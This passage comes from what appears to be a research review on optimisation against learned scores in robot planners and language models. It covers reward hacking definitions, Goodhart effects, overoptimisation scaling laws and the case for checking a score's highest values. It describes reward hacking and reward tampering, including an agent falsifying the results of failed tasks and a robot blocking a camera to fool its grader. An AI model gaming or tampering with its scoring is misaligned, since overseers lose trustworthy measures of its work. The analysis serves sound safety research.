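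*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar contrast in another world model. The model could distinguish between candidates proposed with the goal in mind, but its rankings of the plans produced by its own gradient-based search were uninformative.

### Success without a good choice

Zhang and Li then compared the small search with the released search, which uses 30 rounds and 300 candidates. For each, they measured success with replanning and when the robot followed a single plan to the end. They also executed all the candidates from the last round of the search that produced the single plan. The table gives success rates in per cent for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes.

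| Task and search | With replanning | Single plan | At least one final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate | Random final candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| Maze, released | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T, small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T, released | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

With replanning, the maze planner succeeded in about 90% of episodes with both the small search and the released search. The top-scored candidate was much better than a random one after the small search, but no better after the released search. Success rates alone do not show this difference, so a high success rate does not validate a score.

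The score was still useful in the released search. It guided 29 rounds of sampling, which raised the success rate of a *random* final candidate on the maze from 34% to 77%. After that, the final choice rarely mattered on Push-T, because the final candidates all succeeded or all failed in 130 of the 144 episodes. On the maze, the candidates' outcomes still differed in 82 episodes. In those, the top-scored candidate succeeded 72% of the time and a random one 74%, so choosing by score sometimes missed good plans that the search had found.

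Replanning made up for many of these misses. On the maze, replanning with the small search scored at most 1,920 candidates per episode and succeeded more often than a single plan chosen after scoring 9,000. But on Push-T, Zhang and Li found that a single plan chosen after scoring 1,920 candidates succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, compared with 36.1% for replanning with the same number of candidates.

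Replanning can compensate for a weak score, as it did in the maze, but it did not do so for the drawer planner, which replanned at every step. A plausible explanation is that the two scores had different kinds of error. New observations give the planner more chances to choose well if the errors vary from one plan to the next, but replanning leads the robot back to the wrong position if the score is consistently higher for that position.

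Improving the ranking did not always improve success. Zhang and Li trained a new score for the maze that halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates. Successes fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 28 when they used it to choose among the planner's candidates, and to 21 when they used it to guide the search. In most of the episodes lost with the new score, its plan ended closer to the goal when they counted velocity as well as position, but the task's success test counts only position.

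*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) likewise finds that planning gains follow a decision-based measure more closely than they follow prediction error.

These measurements also have limits. Zhang and Li executed many candidates from exactly the same state, which requires a resettable simulator, so they could not repeat the test on a real robot. They also collected candidates only at the first decision of each episode. In their experiments, the score added little at the end of a search, and a larger search never lowered the success of a single plan.

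*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) gives a small example of more search causing a robot to fail its task. Chen replayed Push-T episodes up to the same point and varied only the number of improvements the planner made to its next plan. With 4, 8 and 12 improvements, the robot succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In one case, additional improvements cut the predicted distance to the goal from 19.7 to 10.3, but the robot failed where it had succeeded with fewer improvements. All the changes in outcome occurred in one of eight scenes, so the experiment shows that more search can cause failure but not how often it does.

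### Choosing between imagined futures

*World action models* generate a sequence of robot actions together with images of their expected results. A planner can sample several such pairs and choose the one with the most promising images. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated household tasks with Cosmos Policy, a model with two billion parameters.

They reset the simulator to each of 48 decision points and executed 16 sampled candidates from each, with the same policy attempting the rest of the task every time. Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. Always choosing a successful candidate where one existed would have raised this to 79.2%. None of the three scores they tested improved on random choice. The model's own value estimate and a vision-language model that judged progress from the images each reached 66.7%, and a measure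 of similarity between the predicted and current images reached 68.8%.

At 42 of the 48 decision points, the candidates all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. At the other six, only about 18% of candidates succeeded, and both the value estimate and the vision-language model picked a failing candidate every time. Six cases are too few to show that the scores are worse than random, since six random picks would all fail with a probability of up to 31%.

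Yuan and colleagues therefore ran a second test, with 64 new decision points from all stages of the tasks, in which the robot carried out each action sequence in full. The best possible choice succeeded 59.4% of the time, a random choice 50.2%, and a choice based on the value estimate 51.6%. Breaking ties at random reduced the last figure to 50.3%, almost the same as random choice.

When every candidate fails, a better set of candidates might help more than a better score. Yuan and colleagues chose more varied sets of four, with actions about a third further apart, but the share of decision points with a successful candidate stayed at 72.9%.

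The scores in this study were weak but not clearly harmful. The search used at most 16 candidates, so the study provides little evidence about what a much larger search would do.

### Training world models that planners exploit less

*The Tail and the Judge*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes changes to the training of both the policy that generates candidates and the model that judges them. It rewards the policy for reaching every level of quality, with the most weight on levels the policy rarely reaches, so that a large sample is more likely to contain an excellent candidate. Its changes to the judge start from the claim that a planner maximising predicted return will seek out the regions where its world model is "most optimistically wrong".

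The thesis links the resulting loss to *sharpness*, which is how steeply the model's training error rises when its weights change slightly. *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima* (Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds in which lower sharpness reduces both the error in the model's value estimates and the difference in performance between the policy that is best according to the model and the one that is truly best.

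To reduce sharpness, they train the world model with an existing method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low error L(w). This method looks for weights whose error stays low under the worst small change ε:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), for all ε no larger than ρ

Here ρ is a chosen radius, not a correlation. In each training step, the program moves the weights in the direction that raises the error fastest, calculates the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. The planner and the policy stay the same.

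On a benchmark where agents learn Atari games from limited experience, the change raised the average score, measured relative to human players, by 27.6%. Scores on a few games rose far more, including a 315% gain on Frostbite. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also report better results on simulated humanoid robots. Training took about 1.7 times as long, and the results depended on the choice of ρ. Each result came from only four or five runs in simulation.

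The method helped most when applied to the part of the model that predicts what happens next, and did harm when applied to the parts that predict reward and value. It may therefore suit a planner like the maze planner, where most of the error came from predicted motion, better than the drawer planner, whose physics was exact and whose errors came from the score. Higher returns are only indirect evidence of less exploitation, because a model that became more accurate everywhere would raise them too.

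*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) changes the training data instead of the weights. For each recorded state and action, a program searches for the small change that most increases the world model's prediction error, and the model then trains on the altered example. This is meant to cover situations that a planner may reach but expert recordings leave out. Because the changes are small, the method directly trains the model only near the recorded data, while a planner that searches hard can move much further away.

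## How this relates to reward hacking

When a planner finds candidates that its score overrates, researchers often say it exploits the score, and many call the result reward hacking. They also use the term for failures that involve no learned score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. Whether a planner's bad choice counts as reward hacking depends on the definition.

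The formal definitions come from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as best-of-N. A *proxy* is a reward, such as a learned score, that developers optimise in place of the true one.

### A definition based on what could go wrong

Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π according to the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected true reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ with

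J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

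The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Suppose the robot could also act at random, cleaning only the attic one day in ten and nothing on the other days. Both the proxy and the true reward would average 0.1. A robot that always cleaned only the kitchen would get a proxy of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy would rank the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can act at random without restriction, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not avoid the problem.

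Even a score that orders every candidate correctly can be hackable. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 2 and learned scores of 0, 1 and 10. Best-of-N with this score always picks the best answer among its samples. But a policy that gives the best answer 20% of the time and the worst answer 80% of the time has an average score of 2 and an average true value of 0.4. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both, so it has a lower score but a higher true value.

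Almost every learned score is hackable by this standard, so the label is not very informative about a particular planner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. They also call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts cases where the proxy underrates an excellent policy, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find such a policy. They claim that learned rewards cannot be safely optimised, but this follows only if "safely" means with a guarantee.

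### A definition based on a starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as a language model before training. Their definition has two conditions:

- The proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- A policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

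The first condition excludes scores that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, which makes things worse when optimised. The second excludes results that are merely disappointing.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, the proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on commuting times. Cars trained on the proxy blocked a motorway entrance, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. Four of the proxies were hand-written, and the fifth was a learned reward model for language-model answers. Training against it lowered the true reward, as measured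 by a larger reward model, from 16.4 to 9.2.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition of hackability relative to a base policy as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. If policies can act at random, any proxy that is hackable relative to a base policy is also hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the reverse is not true.

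The two definitions differ on the made-up score from earlier, whose top 1% of answers are mostly wrong. A random pick is correct 49% of the time, best-of-6 84%, best-of-64 52% and best-of-256 16%. Going from 6 answers to 64 raises the learned score and lowers true value, which is the kind of change Skalse and colleagues describe. It is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because 52% is still above the random pick's 49%. Best-of-256, at 16%, meets both definitions.

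Gui and colleagues use a third threshold. They call any decline caused by a larger N *inference-time reward hacking*, even if the result stays above a random pick. Such failures were rare in the public collections of scored answers they examined, and all occurred in code generation.

The catastrophic Goodhart that Kwa and colleagues describe does not meet the second condition above, because true value stays at the base policy's level instead of falling below it.

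### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The definitions above classify failures by their result, but in 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant classified them by cause, dividing Goodhart's law into four kinds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise the four kinds as follows.

- *Regressional*: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between them. An example is choosing basketball players by height alone.
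- *Extremal*: optimisation moves beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal, and the relationship is different there.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising one may not affect the other.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims tries to game the proxy.

The optimizer's curse with random errors is a regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* suggests this is the easiest kind to overcome, because a Bayesian correction can account for the noise. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour may change sharply once optimisation becomes strong enough.

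### Four cases

The table applies these ideas to four cases. "Ordinary proposals" are candidates from the system before selection or training has changed what it does.

| Case | Does the score rise while true value falls? | Does true value end below the starting point? | Kind of Goodhart effect | Would checking the top-scored ordinary proposals reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 with noisy scores | No | No | Regressional | Yes |
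| Robot arm parks in an overrated corner | Yes | Yes | Extremal | Partly |
| Language model learns an overrated phrase | Yes, if the phrase crowds out better answers | Only if the loss exceeds the other gains from training | Extremal, often causal | Usually not |
| Agent interferes with the scoring process | Yes, if its real work gets worse | Only if its real work becomes worse than at the start | Causal, or adversarial | No |

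In the earlier example, where true values and errors are both standard Gaussian, the best-of-3 winner has an average score of 1.20 and an average true value of 0.60, while a random pick averages 0 on both. The winner is overrated but still better than average, so this is not reward hacking under either definition. One winner in four is worth less than the average proposal, but that doesn't change the result because both definitions compare expected values. Checking the winners would show that their scores are about twice their true values on average, but that selecting them is still worthwhile.

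In the arm that used the drawer planner with computer-generated labels, harder search raised the learned score of the planner's episodes but left their true return below the starting policy's. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as extremal Goodhart. The case also appears to satisfy the first condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the score ordered most held-out clips correctly and many of those clips came from noisy runs of the starting policy.

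Checking proposals along the starting policy's normal path would have given a warning, because the score barely correlated with true value there. But this check might have missed the corner, which the arm reached only after many choices. Bakshi and Bose conclude that a check has to include both the planner's own proposals and states the starting policy never visited.

Suppose the answers people prefer often include the phrase "I checked each step". The reward model may then rate that phrase highly. If careful writers use it more often, the phrase is a real sign of quality in the training data. When the language model adds it to a careless answer, this is causal Goodhart, because the phrase doesn't make the answer correct. It is also extremal Goodhart if the trained model uses the phrase far more often than anyone did in the data.

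Such a phrase may be too rare for a check to find. If the starting model uses it in one answer per million, a sample of 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of containing it. Best-of-256 would encounter it on about one prompt in 4,000. But if each round of training doubled its frequency, it would appear in nearly every answer after 20 rounds. This growth may be hard to start, since Shang and colleagues proved that errors on very rare outputs have almost no early effect. It starts more easily if milder versions of the phrase also score well. Checking the trained model's answers could then reveal an error that was almost absent from the starting model's.

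Training may improve the model's mathematics while also teaching it the phrase. If the model's answers are better overall than before, this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even if the answers would be better still without the phrase.

### When an agent acts on the scoring process

The fourth case is called *reward tampering*. Skalse and colleagues describe it as corrupting the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the result. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

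Testing a grader on honest programs cannot rule out tampering. Even if every honest program, including the best one, gets exactly the score it deserves, this shows only that the grader works when a program leaves it alone. If an agent changes the grader's input or replaces the result, the recorded score no longer comes from the process that the tester checked, so testing more honest programs would not help.

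The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward could in principle penalise all tampering if the description of the situation included the tampering's effects. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings is close to the boundary. A simulated robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from the base policy's 5.9 to 2.4. A tester who put the robot in the sprinkler and counted the watered plants would discover the error. An agent that can write files or run programs has many more ways to affect a measurement, and a tester cannot try them all.

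An agent can also tamper without meeting the second definition. Suppose it solves more tasks than before and falsifies the results of the tasks it fails. If the true reward counts only solved tasks, it ends higher than it started. The falsification lowers the true reward only if the designer has included honesty in it.

### The curves that made overoptimisation measurable

Much of the later work on learned scores builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before quality falls. Measuring quality with people would have taken a very large number of judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,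 on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the smaller models and measured the results with the large one.

They used two methods, best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and expressed the change from the starting model as d = √KL. If R(d) is the gain in true score, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. α sets the gain from early search, and β sets how quickly errors cancel it. The second formula implies an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot hold there.

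Under the formula for best-of-N, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Under these formulas, overoptimisation can continue well past the peak before the result is worse than the starting model. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. Best-of-N then peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about N = 147, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000 and reaches zero only at about N = 24 million. The range between the peak and that point would therefore count as overoptimisation, but not as reward hacking relative to the starting model.

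Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The constants changed smoothly as reward models got larger. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

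Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. Best-of-N only selects among answers from the starting model, so its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Each reinforcement learning step changes the model produced by the previous step, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may not affect either score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare search pressure between methods.

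The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the true score with the learned score instead. Reinforcement learning produced a larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher peak in true score. A KL penalty did not improve the true score reached at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

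Independent Gaussian noise cannot explain the decline in true value, because it makes true value grow more slowly than the score but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of another kind or other Goodhart effects were involved.

Their true standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment cannot reveal mistakes that standard shared with the smaller reward models. Laidlaw and colleagues decided not to train a language model on their larger reward model because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

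Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the win rates of these methods, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Bakshi and Bose's curve for robot planners has the same form as the best-of-N formula.

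### Two training studies from 2026

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-written proxy rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% (chance level) to 7%.

The share of the model's responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but responses could contain at most 256 tokens, and the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet distinguish this explanation from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help.

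The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. I calculate from their published rates that the average true reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

The correlation between this proxy and the true reward stayed near zero during training. If it was also near zero for the starting model, then under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition the proxy would count as a bad score from the start, not a hacked one. Comparing the proxy with correctness on a few hundred ordinary answers could have shown this before training began.

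*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes overoptimisation to a learned reward model that stays fixed while the language model changes. It lists length, formatting, emojis and particular phrases among the features that trained models exploit. The paper's method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the language model's internal activations and updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. Compared with ordinary training, R2M raised win rates by 5.2–8.0 points on a dialogue benchmark (2.9–6.1 after correcting for length) and by 6.3 points on a summarisation task.

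These gains are only indirect evidence of less overoptimisation, because the updates use no new human judgments. For each prompt, the method treats the highest-scored answer as preferred and the lowest-scored as rejected. If a poor answer scores highest because it contains a phrase the scorer overrates, the update still treats it as the better answer.

### Which reward hacking is an error at the top of the score

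Reward hacking comes from an error at the top of the score if the scoring model works as built but gives a poor candidate one of the highest scores. The overrated corner and the overrated phrase are both examples. An independent evaluator can find such errors by judging enough high-scoring candidates from the policy that will be used, which for the phrase is the trained model.

Skalse and colleagues mention another example, a robot that misled the reward model by placing itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. The camera and the reward model were working normally, and a person watching from another angle could have seen the mistake.

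The legal proxy failed for a different reason, since it did not measure correctness at any level of the score. Tampering is different again, because the recorded number is no longer the score the developers tested.

Errors in the highest scores can cause reward hacking without any intent, so a system that keeps choosing overrated candidates is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. In best-of-N, the language model writes its answers without seeing their scores, and a program returns the highest-scoring one, which favours answers whose scores are too high. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of outputs that score above average, whatever made them score well.

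Tampering can also be unintentional. The tomato-watering robot, for example, ended up in the sprinkler through ordinary training on its proxy. An agent that can reason about how its work is scored might interfere on purpose, but measuring score errors won't show whether it did, because that depends on how the agent chose its actions.

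## The argument for checking the top of a score before deployment

Designers adopt a learned score to avoid judging every candidate, so a check of its highest values has to justify its cost. The argument for making one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The planner acts on the top of the score.
2. Good average accuracy does not imply accuracy there.
3. Errors there can cost more than the search gains.
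4. People can measure true value there at an acceptable cost.
5. They should therefore measure it before the planner relies on the score.

All four premises have exceptions, which limit the planners that the conclusion covers.

### How much of the top a planner uses

A weak search rarely selects a candidate from the top of the score range. Best-of-4 takes its answer from the top 1% of scores about 4% of the time, so even total failure there would lower its average performance only slightly. About 94% of its selections come from the upper half of the ranking. The first premise would be more accurate if it said that a planner acts on whichever part of the score range its search pressure selects, and designers should check that part.

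A planner that optimizes only weakly may still rely on the score's highest values if it chooses often. Best-of-4 picks an action from the top 0.1% in only 0.4% of choices, but a robot that makes 150 independent choices per episode will do so at least once in about 45% of episodes. This hardly matters if the robot can correct a bad choice later, but it matters a great deal if one bad choice could injure someone.

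Operators can also increase the search after deployment, and a check made for the smaller search no longer covers all the scores the planner can reach. But if the search stays limited and its mistakes are small and recoverable, the objection holds, and designers have little reason to check the very highest scores.

### Average accuracy, measured on the right candidates

A score's average accuracy cannot guarantee that its highest values are accurate, but it may predict their accuracy well enough in practice. In the one large comparison, covering 65 task and reward model pairs, Gui and colleagues found that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted failures about as well as a statistic computed from the highest scores.

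However, they measured it on the answers that best-of-N selects from, and they knew which were correct, so they had already done the laborious part of a check. Bakshi and Bose got no such warning from held-out accuracy, which they measured on other clips. The choice of candidates to test therefore seems to matter more than the choice of statistic.

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) gives another example, with models that judge whether statements about a video are true. Evaluators can test such a model on different kinds of false statement, such as denials that an event happened or statements that closely match the video's content. A model chosen for its accuracy on a mixture of false statements was 7.5 points more accurate on that mixture than one chosen for its accuracy on denials (95% interval 2.5 to 12.2).

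A guarantee about accepted answers can also fail to show what matters for a search, which is whether selecting by the score still improves the answers. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) studies verifiers that accept or reject a language model's reasoning on mathematics problems. Designers can set the acceptance threshold to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. The paper points out that if they calibrate this limit before selection, it doesn't establish whether selection helps.

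These replies don't fully answer the objection. Gui and colleagues' results suggest that if a score ranks the planner's own proposals well, its highest values are usually sound too, at least in searches no larger than the 32 answers per prompt in their comparison. Average accuracy on those proposals is therefore a sensible first check, but designers need the value-by-rank curve to find out how large a search can become before it does harm.

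### What errors at the top cost

Searching with an imperfect score is not always harmful. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) proves that if true value and score are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scoring candidate achieves a fraction ρ of the gain a perfect score would give, for any number of candidates.

Under a Gaussian model, a planner whose score has a correlation of 0.7 with true value needs about 3,500 candidates to match what a perfect score achieves with 100. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) notes that in this model an imperfect score makes true value rise more slowly as the search grows, but never makes it fall. In the paper's experiments, however, true value fell in a minimal domain and only levelled off in a richer one.

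*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of purely random grading errors. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. An exact grader judged the answers, a fixed share of its verdicts were flipped at random, and a program used the resulting verdicts to select answers.

| Verifier | Correct answers with best-of-32 |
|---|---|
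| Exact grader | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% |

Flipping 10% of the verdicts did so much damage partly because correct answers can be scarce. If 2 of 32 answers are correct, the flips cause about three incorrect answers to pass. A random pick among the answers that pass is then correct about 42% of the time, still much better than the 6% for a random pick among all 32. With half the verdicts flipped, the result was statistically indistinguishable from not selecting.

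Learned scores can do worse because their errors may depend on the candidate. In Bakshi and Bose's plate task, hard search with the score trained on 500 generated labels lost 675 points. Hard search with a perfect score gained only 28 points, because the default policy was already close to the best possible.

Bakshi and Bose also prove that the guarantee for hard search weakens as the number of proposals grows. Suppose the scores of 256 proposals are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The top score is typically about 2.8 above the average. In the worst case, almost all the error falls on that one proposal and inflates its score by about 8, so its true value is about 5.2 below the average. With only four proposals, the top score is typically about 1.0 above the average and the largest possible error is about 0.9, so the planner can expect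 a small gain even in the worst case. These worst cases do not show how errors usually fall.

Measured failures were rare: answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average in only six of the 65 pairings. But that comparison used just 32 answers per prompt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. It reports that correct answers scored higher on average but that incorrect ones may dominate the highest scores, and that accuracy did not always improve as more answers were sampled. The paper suggests that reward hacking may therefore be frequent in practice. How often large searches fail remains uncertain, because this evidence is only suggestive. A wide spread in the scores of incorrect answers is not a measured loss of accuracy.

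Replanning made up for the maze planner's errors but not for the drawer planner's. Search is also safe if the errors have light tails and are independent of true value. But to establish that independence, designers would have to compare scores with true values, either for their own planner or for others similar enough to justify the assumption.

### When nobody can measure true value

Some checks take little effort. A program can test code, and a simulator can execute a robot's plans. Evaluators can check best-of-N by judging only the winners, and 100 winners are enough to estimate the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, however large N is.

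Checks by people are less reliable. Bakshi and Bose used comparisons of 100 pairs of the drawer planner's proposals to set how hard it searched. When the same researcher compared the pairs and provided the labels for the score, the planner relied too heavily on the score and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's comparisons, it barely searched and opened the drawer every time. Each researcher marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, which left mostly the easier pairs. Correcting for the ties raised the first result to 10 openings in 10 runs.

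Replacing people with several language models does not guarantee independent judgments. Iyengar found that at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. Extra judges helped only where their mistakes differed enough. Using nine judgments instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, but lowered it by a quarter on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

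A valid check can also be too strict to be useful. In *Certified by Abstention*, calibrating on already-selected answers restored the guarantee, but with best-of-32, the verifier then accepted an average of at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main settings.

Designers may have to repeat a check when they change the model that generates proposals. Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a language model with 70 billion parameters passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from one with 8 billion. The difference disappeared when he adjusted the threshold so that correct answers from both models passed equally often.

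Some true values cannot be measured before deployment. A ten-year investment takes ten years to evaluate, and testing a plan that might destroy a machine risks destroying it. People may also be unable to judge a research plan that is more sophisticated than any they could write. Simulators and early results help, but they are also proxies whose highest values may be unchecked. The fourth premise has no available defense in such cases.

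Rare disasters are also hard to rule out. If evaluators judge 300 independent winners and find no disaster, they can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 1%, but a planner that makes a million choices could still cause thousands of disasters. Evaluators also can't use these results to show that a larger search is safe, however many winners they judge. Designers can limit each search to the number of proposals used in testing, but a rare disaster could still occur within that limit.

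### An agent that discounts its own scores

A capable agent might make the check unnecessary by distrusting its own highest scores. This idea comes up in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022). Turner and Baker criticise a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high rating. Such an actor would look for plans that fool the grader, and they doubt that anyone can build a grader that withstands this.

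In one example, a child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, while another child cares about working hard. As the first child gets better at predicting his mother's ratings, he starts to look for things that she would wrongly rate highly. The second child has no reason to do this. The criticism applies to making the rating the goal, not to ordinary comparison of plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the most enjoyable is not trying to fool their own judgment.

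In the discussion, a reader suggests that an agent should also predict the results of using a particular method to generate plans. The agent would foresee that searching every possible plan for the highest score will find an overrated one, and reject that method. Turner agrees that capable agents would want to reduce the optimizer's curse, because this gets them more of what they want.

Another reader, Wei Dai, replies that even if an agent excludes some plans, it still chooses the highest-rated of the rest. Dai adds that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and cults. Turner answers that other people usually design those traps, and that he rarely considers more than three plans himself. Dai responds that many harmful ideologies come from sincere attempts to answer hard questions, and Turner partly accepts this. Dai also suggests making the evaluation harder to fool, as grant-makers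 do when they expect misleading proposals.

Even an agent that wants to discount its scores needs to know by how much. Stuart Armstrong shows the difficulty in *All I know is Goodhart*. Suppose an agent knows that true value equals the score plus an unknown correction, and considers every possible correction exactly as likely as its opposite. The corrections then cancel:

expected true value = score + 0

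The agent still chooses the highest-scoring action when it has information that the score may be wrong, unless it also has some information about how the score is wrong.

Armstrong argues for self-discounting in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. In his example, the designers tell the agent five variables that people care about, and that people also care about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. The true value depends on the lowest of the variables that matter. If 40 of the 1,000 are hard to increase, there is about a 98.5% chance that at least one of them matters. This information about the missing part of the score makes the agent much more cautious, because it has to protect nearly all the variables.

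A Bayesian correction needs similar information about the noise. Turner and Baker warn that a search over a very wide range of plans will find any large flaw in the assumed prior or noise. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* withdraws its writer's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional Goodhart, the kind that random errors cause. An agent also cannot safely infer the noise from how closely copies of its score agree.

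If an agent wrongly predicts that a plan will open a drawer, it can discover the error by trying the plan. But if its score wrongly treats a closed drawer as success, trying the plan won't reveal the error unless the agent has other evidence about what people wanted.

Discounting its own scores could help an agent that already has good information about its errors, or that can test uncertain plans safely. It does not replace the check, because the right discount depends on the error the check is meant to measure. An agent capable enough to recognise this would have a reason to want the check.

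### When a check is worth its price

Suppose that, compared with not searching, a search gains 1 if the top of the score is sound and loses 8 if it is not. These figures are invented. If p is the chance that the top is unsound, the average result of searching is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 8 = 1 − 9p

Not searching gives 0, so searching breaks even at p = 1/9, or about 11%.

At p = 10%, searching without a check is worth 0.1. With a perfect check, the designers would search only if the top were sound, which would be worth 0.9 on average. The check therefore adds 0.8, even though searching without it is already slightly better than not searching.

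Below the break-even point, a perfect check is worth the average loss it prevents. Above that point, the designers would not search without the check, so it is worth the average gain it makes possible. The table keeps the gain at 1 and varies the loss.

| Loss if the top is unsound | Break-even chance | Value of check at p = 1% | At p = 10% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
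| 8 | 11% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

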